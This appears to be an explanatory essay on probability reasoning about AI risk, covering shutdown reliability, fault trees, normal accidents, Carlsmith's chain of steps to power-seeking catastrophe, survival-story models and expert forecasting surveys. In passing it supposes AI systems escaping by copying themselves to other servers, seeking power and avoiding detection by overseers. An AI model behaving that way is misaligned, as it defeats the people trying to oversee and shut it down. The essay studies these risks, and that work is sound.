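Averaging probabilities would be a serious mistake in planning a shutdown that requires several conditions to all hold. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, the average is 95% whether there are six conditions or sixty.

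### What multiplication gives for a shutdown

If the six conditions are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them hold is

0.95^6 ≈ 74%.

If a shutdown depends on six independent conditions and each holds 90% of the time, it works about 53% of the time (0.9^6). For it to work 95% of the time, each condition would have to hold about 99.1% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the six probabilities for a real AI system.

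Small risks also build up when people use a system many times. Suppose each deployment of an AI agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure. Over 200 independent deployments, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

A team that watches any one deployment will probably see nothing go wrong. If the team judges the whole programme by that experience, it will make the mistake that Bar-Hillel's participants made when they turned down the disjunctive bet.

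### When failures share a cause

Real failures are often not independent. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire. One reactor had five emergency systems for cooling its core, but their control cables ran close together. The fire damaged all five systems, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) recount in *Facts vs. Fears*. Operators managed to keep the core cool with other pumps.

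Suppose each of five backup systems has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a fire that disables all five, the chance of losing them all is at least 1 in 100, a thousand times higher.

A shared cause of failure has the opposite effect on a chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a company's network is down 5% of the time, none of the six shutdown conditions holds while it is down, and nothing else goes wrong. Each condition then holds 95% of the time, and the shutdown also works 95% of the time, compared with 74% if the failures were independent. If the failures never coincided, the six 5% chances would add up to 30%, and the shutdown would work only 70% of the time. So when each condition is 95% reliable, the shutdown could work anywhere from 70% to 95% of the time.

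A lower chance of failure isn't always better. If all 200 deployed agents are copies of one model and fail under exactly the same circumstances, the chance of any failure drops from 87% to 1%, but if one fails, they all fail at once. The average number of failures is two in both cases. A company can probably clean up after two separate failures, whereas 200 at once might overwhelm it. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are more likely to share a flaw than 200 human employees are.

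### Causes that are missing from the list

Before engineers can calculate how likely a system is to fail, they need a list of what could go wrong. They often draw it as a fault tree, a diagram that splits a failure into its possible causes and then splits those causes further. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when large parts of such a diagram are missing.

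Their tree listed reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some participants saw a version with three of the main branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems".

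| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the answers of similar people who saw the full tree: 93 students and 13 mechanics. It measures consistency between groups, not how often cars really fail for each reason. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely.

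With the same branches missing, the students moved about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but these figures show a larger difference. An experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

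Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested three possible explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the diagram to be complete. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about branches could add to it.

The number of branches affects people's judgments, as does what the branches cover. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two, people judged the same causes to be more important.

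A company planning for AI failures might draw a tree with branches for software bugs, bad data and malicious users. If the tree has no branch for an agent that copies itself to another company's servers, reviewers may hardly notice. The tree could also lead them to overestimate the risk of escape, if it had ten branches for exotic ways of escaping and one for "human error". Applying the experiment to AI is an inference, but the reviewers would be doing much the same task as the mechanics, with far less experience of the failures.

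### Systems that build up over time

A fault tree shows a system at one moment, but people also misjudge quantities that build up over time. Researchers use "stock" for such a quantity, like the water in a bath, and "flows" for the rates at which it fills and drains. Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave students a problem about water flowing in and out of a bath, and only 36% answered one version correctly.

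Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2009), studied an even simpler problem that Sterman had designed. Participants see a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute. They answer four questions: when the most people entered, when the most left, when the store held the most people, and when it held the fewest. In Sterman's original test at MIT, nearly everyone answered the first two correctly, but only about 40% could tell when the store was fullest, and about 30% when it was emptiest. The store is fullest when departures begin to exceed arrivals, but many people chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

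Cronin and colleagues concluded from further experiments that trouble reading graphs, an unfamiliar setting and lack of motivation could not explain the mistakes. They also tried bar charts, tables and text. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* disputes this and argues that the way researchers pose the problem can hide what people understand.

If the error is as common as it seems, it could affect how people supervise AI. Suppose a company launches 100 AI agents a day and retires 40. After a scare, it cuts launches to 50 a day. The number of agents running still grows by 10 a day, but a manager who tracks only launches might think the company's exposure had fallen.

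In *The Logic of Failure*, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes giving people much harder problems of this kind. In one study, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small fictional town. The computer program tracked more than 2,000 variables, including housing, jobs and the profits of the town's watch factory. Some mayors left the town prosperous and others ruined it. The successful ones made more decisions, asked more often why things happened and checked the effects of their decisions.

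In another simulation, 12 people tried to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Most began by improving medicine and the food supply. The population grew and within a few simulated years outgrew the food supply, causing a famine. Each improvement had worked as intended, but the participants had dealt with problems one at a time and hadn't considered how the solutions would affect one another.

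The results depend on equations that Dörner's team wrote, and the participants had only a few sessions to learn them. Real mayors have advisers and years of experience. Still, the differences between the mayors of Lohhausen suggest that failure wasn't inevitable and that checking the effects of a decision helps.

### Whether some accidents are inevitable

Dörner blamed people's thinking for many failures, whereas the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the design of the systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that technologies with two properties will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The first property, interactive complexity, means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that operators can't quickly work out what is happening. The second, tight coupling, means that one event leads to the next too quickly, and with too little slack, for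 people to step in.

Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to inadequate training and the design of the control room. Perrow thought better training would help only a little, because the next accident would involve a different combination of faults. He also warned that extra safety devices can add complexity.

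Complexity and tight coupling are each easier to manage without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can sort out a mix-up over exam rooms the next day. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Knight Capital's trading program was both complex and tightly coupled. Removing the new code from seven servers unexpectedly activated an old function on them, and the exchanges filled the resulting orders before anyone could review them. An AI model that drafts letters for someone to read before sending is loosely coupled, however complicated it is inside. The same model becomes part of a tightly coupled system if it can make payments by itself.

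The main counterexamples to Perrow's theory are organisations that run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations trained constantly, had several people check each critical step, and were willing to let whoever knew most about a problem take charge, whatever their rank. On a carrier, where planes land on a short, crowded deck and many of the crew are very young, even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing.

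Perrow's supporters reply that a clean record can be partly luck. A plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has about a 74% chance of going 30 years without one (0.99^30). Scott Sagan compared the two theories using records of how the American military handled nuclear weapons, and found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow.

The carriers nevertheless show that good organisation can greatly reduce accidents, even if it can't rule them out. But the Navy had decades to learn, plenty of money and equipment that changed slowly. AI companies release new models every few months, so their staff have less time to learn how each one fails. Anyone on a carrier may stop an operation, and AI companies could adopt that rule more easily than they could gain the Navy's experience.

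### Detailed stories and detailed reassurances

People who overestimate how likely a long chain of events is may trust a safety plan too much, and may also find a long story about an AI catastrophe too convincing. Yudkowsky illustrates this bias with a famous study in which 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice. When they ranked statements about her by probability, 89% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

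Some students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she wasn't a feminist. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that far fewer people made the error when he asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. But the error also appears in bets where the wording leaves less room for doubt. In one, 125 students each chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The sequence green-red-green-red-red-red contains red-green-red-red-red, so it can't come up without the shorter one. Yet 65% bet on the longer sequence, probably because its share of green was closer to the die's.

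Details can also affect what people will pay. Business students due to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights and only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, even though that covered the most.

A story in which a named company loses control of its newest model in 2029, after a price war and a stolen password, is therefore less probable than its vividness suggests. The same is true of detailed reassurances. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses a danger by giving five reasons. How reassuring they are depends on whether safety requires all five to be true or only one. If each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of safety is 0.9^5, or about 59%, when all five are required, and 99.999% when any one is enough.

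### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known chain of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. He estimated the chance that each step would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities together.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
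|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI agents that can plan becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making such agents safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these agents seek power in harmful ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
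| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers can see which of Carlsmith's six probabilities they disagree with. Someone who gives the third step 80% instead of 40% gets a total of about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, reviewing the argument, put the total above 75%, which requires giving each step more than 75%.

Yudkowsky warns that splitting a claim into many stages can make almost anything look improbable, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving each stage a 50% chance put Trump's overall chance at about 2% (0.5^6 is 1.6%), and he won the nomination the next year. Yudkowsky objects to the method. Trump's win alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events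 with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty.

In his account, people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes. First, they don't raise the later probabilities enough to account for success in the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived two stages that experts expected to eliminate him is probably stronger than the experts thought. If his chances at the six stages were 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, his chance of surviving all of them would be about 20%. Second, people avoid probabilities close to 100%, even for steps that are nearly certain. Third, they overlook other routes to the same result. For example, Carlsmith's steps cover AI systems that seek power, so his 5% excludes a catastrophe in which terrorists use an obedient AI to make a weapon.

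This warning is compatible with the marble experiments, in which people overestimated the probability of combined events, because those people judged the combination by intuition, without multiplying. Someone who multiplies, and gives every step a cautious middling probability, can easily end up with an estimate that is too low.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might avoid destruction. They name four:

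- **technical plateau**, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- **cultural plateau**, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- **alignment**, in which extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- **oversight**, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues apply this calculation to several sets of beliefs.

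| Type of believer | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

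The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper applies this figure to their chances of survival, but those are about 34% and 99.99%, which differ only threefold.) People who reason in the same way can therefore disagree enormously about the overall chance of destruction because they disagree modestly about each way of surviving.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together would need more than a 75% chance of working in the remaining 20% of cases to keep the total risk below 5%. Their paper counts a drastic fall in population and a permanent loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as "destruction". It also covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate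 runs only to 2070, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Shared causes matter here, as they did at Browns Ferry. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems they raise for alignment would also make oversight harder. For example, an AI in conflict with people would probably try to avoid detection. If oversight has only a 20% chance of working once alignment has failed, the moderate optimist's total rises from 6.25% to 10%.

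Rory Svarc, of the consultancy Arb Research, thinks Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that alignment is so doubtful. In *Defending Alignment*, he argues that conflicting goals needn't end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. An AI might want some power without wanting enough to endanger everyone, just as a parent wants some money to care for a child without wanting all of it. Svarc says they would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to seek power even if doing so destroys humanity. If his criticism persuades the moderate optimist to raise the chance that alignment succeeds from 50% to 90%, the total risk of destruction falls to 1.25%.

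### How the choice of steps drives the answer

Carlsmith's argument and the survival stories have the same mathematical form, because in both a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. One can also frame the problem so that survival requires several things to go right. Cappelen and colleagues come close to this when they discuss the long run. They expect new AI abilities to outpace safety methods from time to time, and humanity would have to survive every such period. With 50 such periods, each carrying an independent 2% chance of destruction, the overall chance of destruction would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

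The two ways of setting up the problem can give opposite answers from identical numbers. Imagine a person who isn't sure about anything to do with AI and answers "70%" to every question. One interviewer lists six steps to catastrophe, much like Carlsmith's, and asks how likely each is once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.7^6 ≈ 12%.

Another interviewer lists six things that must go right. Developers have to align their systems, keep thieves from copying them, resist pressure to release them too early, keep terrorists from misusing them, notice failures in time and be able to shut the systems down. If each has a 70% chance of going right, the chance that all six do is again about 12%, so the chance of catastrophe seems to be 88%.

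The second calculation is wrong if humanity could survive some of these failures. For example, a company might release a system too early and still manage to turn it off. The first is wrong if its list omits some routes to catastrophe. In both cases the result depends mostly on the interviewer's list, because the person would have answered "70%" to nearly any question.

The number of steps wouldn't matter if people gave accurate probabilities. An event with a 10% chance can be split into six steps that average about 68%, or into twenty that average about 89%. But someone who answers "70%" for every step will get 12% from six steps and less than 0.1% from twenty. Someone who never goes above 99% for any step can't put a hundred-step plan's chance of success above 37%. If the same person never goes below 1% for any danger, they will estimate at least a 63% chance of disaster from a hundred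 independent dangers.

The fault-tree experiments are another reason to distrust both kinds of list. Cappelen and colleagues mention possible ways to survive beyond their main four, including a stalemate between rival AI systems and good luck, and suggest that readers could add a category for "other survival stories". Readers who behave like the students with the shortened car diagram will give that category too little weight and overestimate the danger. The same error will make them underestimate the danger when they read about a single path to catastrophe, because they will give too little weight to the paths it leaves out.

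A forecaster can check for these errors by estimating the chance of catastrophe from one list and the chance of survival from the other. If the two estimates add up to far more or far less than 100%, at least one of the lists or its probabilities must be wrong.

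## Whether experts judge AI risk better than the public

Most people would ask an expert how likely AI is to go wrong in a particular way, and three kinds of knowledge could make someone an expert. Machine-learning researchers know what current systems can do and where they fail. Safety researchers have studied how a system might deceive the people who oversee it or resist being shut down. Superforecasters may know little about AI, but they have a record of assigning accurate probabilities to events. Few people have all three kinds, and the groups give very different estimates.

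### Expertise without feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein at first disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had catalogued its errors, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

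Kahneman later illustrated the need for feedback by comparing two kinds of doctor. An anaesthetist usually sees the effect of a decision quickly, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may never find out, and so has less chance to learn from the mistake.

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe are worse off than the radiologist, because no such catastrophe has happened for them to learn from. A machine-learning researcher may find out within days whether a new training method works, but this mainly improves their judgement of training methods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialist knowledge is a poor guide to accuracy even when forecasts can be checked against outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts, who were hardly more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

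Superforecasters learned from feedback. Tetlock and his colleagues picked them from the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting competition that began in 2011. But according to a reader's comment beneath *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, such forecasts look two years ahead or less, far short of 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers forecast the chance of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. About 30 of the experts were AI specialists. Both groups answered the same questions, discussed their reasons in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

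It's hard to reward people for being right about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored better when these predictions were closer to what the others said. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), who reviewed ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, class such measures as "intersubjective". Some evidence suggests that people who score well on these measures also make better short-range forecasts.

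The median estimates for AI were as follows. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
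| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show who was right. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters a 99.62% chance. The evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of

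0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03,

which is almost nothing. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to keep score.

Some of the gap comes from different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compared the answers with the same people's forecasts without that assumption.

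| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if general AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if general AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Over the longer period, the experts' estimate was only about twice the superforecasters'. The superforecasters seem to have thought that the danger was smaller and would also come later. These figures are rough, because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the later questions defined extinction less precisely.

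The groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity this century. They may have thought work on AI was underfunded.

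### What the tournament reveals about each group

Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, below the median superforecaster's estimate. That would be a reason to prefer low estimates if reciprocal scores predict long-range accuracy, but nobody knows whether they do, and the top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

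Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have scored well because they knew their colleagues' habits.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates would be, an error that can be checked against the recorded answers. Someone can misjudge what others believe and still be right about AI, but a person who thinks most informed people share their fears has less reason to question those fears.

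Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear weapons and disease. Expertise in AI can't explain that pattern. Some people may think civilisation is fragile in general, or may be more willing than others to give an estimate like 5%. Short-term accuracy didn't explain the differences between participants either, since it had almost no correlation with long-term views of risk.

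### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 and uses it to study risks as well as AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a group of 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the American public about catastrophic risk. It published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

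One question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a disaster of this size, although superforecasters in 2022 had been far less worried than experts about extinction. They may think that AI accidents will be common but that extinction is very unlikely.

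Neither the public's lower figure nor its answer in the Yahoo/YouGov poll sums up how worried people are about AI. The lower figure fits the view that ordinary people are complacent, but a majority of Americans in the poll thought AI would probably become impossible to control. Someone can fear a loss of control and still not expect a power failure or cyberattack that kills 50 people.

The experts also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% in a "slow" scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in a "rapid" scenario, where AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at physical and intellectual tasks.

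Suppose someone accepts both figures and thinks these are the only two futures. Their overall estimate is

2% + 8% × chance of rapid progress.

A person who gives rapid progress a 25% chance arrives at a 4% risk, while a person who gives it a 75% chance arrives at 8%. The second estimate is twice the first, even though both people agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. Part of the gap in the tournament also came from beliefs about timing.

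### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, gives much higher numbers. Its organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous abilities. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. That number fell to five if companies and governments took practical precautions.

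The Delphi study set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than the tournament did. It counted any outcome that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to something like democracy, while the tournament required about 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005, so an AI failure that did as much damage would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

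Even so, the Delphi experts seem more worried than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They gave dangerous abilities alone a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The panel's experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to any AI event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Delphi study had 23 other risks to add. If all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

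1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 89%,

because the remaining six each had more than a 5% chance. The true total would be lower, since the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could come under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". The organisers could have checked how far people allowed for this by asking for the chance of any AI catastrophe at all.

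Part of the difference may arise because the Delphi figures are averages, whereas the panel's are medians. A few very worried people can raise an average a lot. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9% but the median is 1%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Small changes to the severity scale could have moved some risks across the 10% line. For harm to AI systems, several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view about the risk. The study is more useful for comparing risks, since the experts judged them all on the same scale. Its introduction also attributes a roughly 3% estimate of extinction from AI to forecasters in the 2022 tournament. That was the AI experts' figure, and the sentence omits the superforecasters' estimate,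 which was one eighth as high.

### Different answers to similar questions

Experts as a group can also contradict themselves when researchers change the wording of a question. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey's median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task.

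They asked 774 of these researchers about the "full automation of labor" instead. They define labor as fully automated when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than 2047.

A job is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job too. The predicted date for jobs therefore shouldn't be later than the one for tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe the question about jobs as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, which would justify a later date. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

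*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in an earlier survey of 352 researchers. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 45 years, but an even chance of doing every job only within 122 years. One possible reason is that the two questions make people imagine different things. Respondents in 2023 considered lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before estimating when every job could be automated, and thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

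The public's estimates of extinction risk are even less stable. The change of format that cut their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million also cut their median for extinction from any cause by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The format changed people's estimates enormously but hardly changed the ratio between them. People rated extinction from AI 40% as likely as extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and 50% as likely when they answered in odds. So a survey may be able to show which risk people think is larger, even if it can't show how large they think either one is.

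### The dispute over "rapid progress"

A report can also misstate the question people answered. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked them to predict a vote share, the percentage of the panel that would choose "rapid" when asked at the end of 2030 which of three scenarios best matched reality.

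The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two numbers differ. To take a simpler example than titotal's, suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

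Her answer would be 26%, although her own probability is 20%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average, 26%. If it penalised the absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, because that is the more likely result.

Two people with very different beliefs could also both answer 50%. One might think rapid progress has a 50% chance and expect the panel to be unanimous either way. The other might expect the panel to split evenly whatever happened.

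The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Because nobody knows how many others misread it too, titotal concluded that the results were hard to interpret.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report's wording but defended the question. In 2030 it can count the panel's votes and score everyone's forecasts, even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Its researchers also noted that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which titotal accepted. titotal suggested adding a question that directly asked people for their own probability, alongside one that could be scored. In a 2026 round, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. This question does ask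 for a probability, but the answer still depends on the respondent's view of the panel as well as their view of AI.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, which left experts who expected less with no lower option. Calling this scenario "slow" might also have made faster progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, people read the same description very differently.

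### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Critics often dismiss experts' views by pointing to their interests. Developers profit from AI, so they have a reason to play down its risks. Safety researchers usually chose their field because they were already worried, and their jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously. Both suspicions are reasonable, but few studies have measured how much these motives affect experts' estimates of the risk.

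There is good evidence that the tournament's experts were unusual. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Its members try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The experts also dropped out more often, 51% compared with 19%, and those who stayed may have been the ones who found the subject most important.

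Choosing participants for their opposing views can exaggerate the disagreement between groups. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. That is a 167-fold gap, compared with the eightfold gap in the tournament. Choosing people this way made sense for a debate, but the results don't show what experts or superforecasters think in general.

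Larger surveys have a different weakness, their low response rates. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and heard from roughly one in seven. Half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the others would have answered, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

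Neither extreme is likely, but some people did decline the survey because of its questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the point of view of people who fear an AI apocalypse.

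Differences in response rates between groups give a sense of how much nonresponse could bias the results. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. If people who put the risk below 5% were also only 69% as likely to reply as everyone else, the share of all researchers giving at least 5% would be about 41%, which is lower than the 50% found among respondents but still substantial. The bias could be larger, though, because people's opinion of the questions may affect whether they reply more than their seniority does.

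In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues that its methods are better than usual for the field. She compares it with another survey that had 53% more participants but a response rate of only 4%. More replies do little to correct bias in who replies.

There is less evidence on developers' motives. In the expert panel's first three rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If working in the industry strongly distorted people's forecasts, a clearer difference should have appeared. But those questions were about progress, not danger, and only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies. Field's survey did ask about danger, but it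 included too few people from industry to test for such a distortion.

Researchers could measure the effect of a financial stake by asking engineers to estimate AI risk before and after they join an AI company, and comparing them with similar engineers who took other jobs. They could study safety researchers the same way. If safety researchers were just as worried before they entered the field, that would show that the field attracts people who are already worried. If they became more worried afterwards, they might have learned something or adopted their colleagues' views.

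### What each kind of expertise improves

The tournament's experts underestimated AI progress by less than the superforecasters did, which suggests that knowing about AI helps people forecast what AI systems will be able to do. The more a superforecaster's low estimate of extinction risk depends on expecting slow progress, the less weight it deserves.

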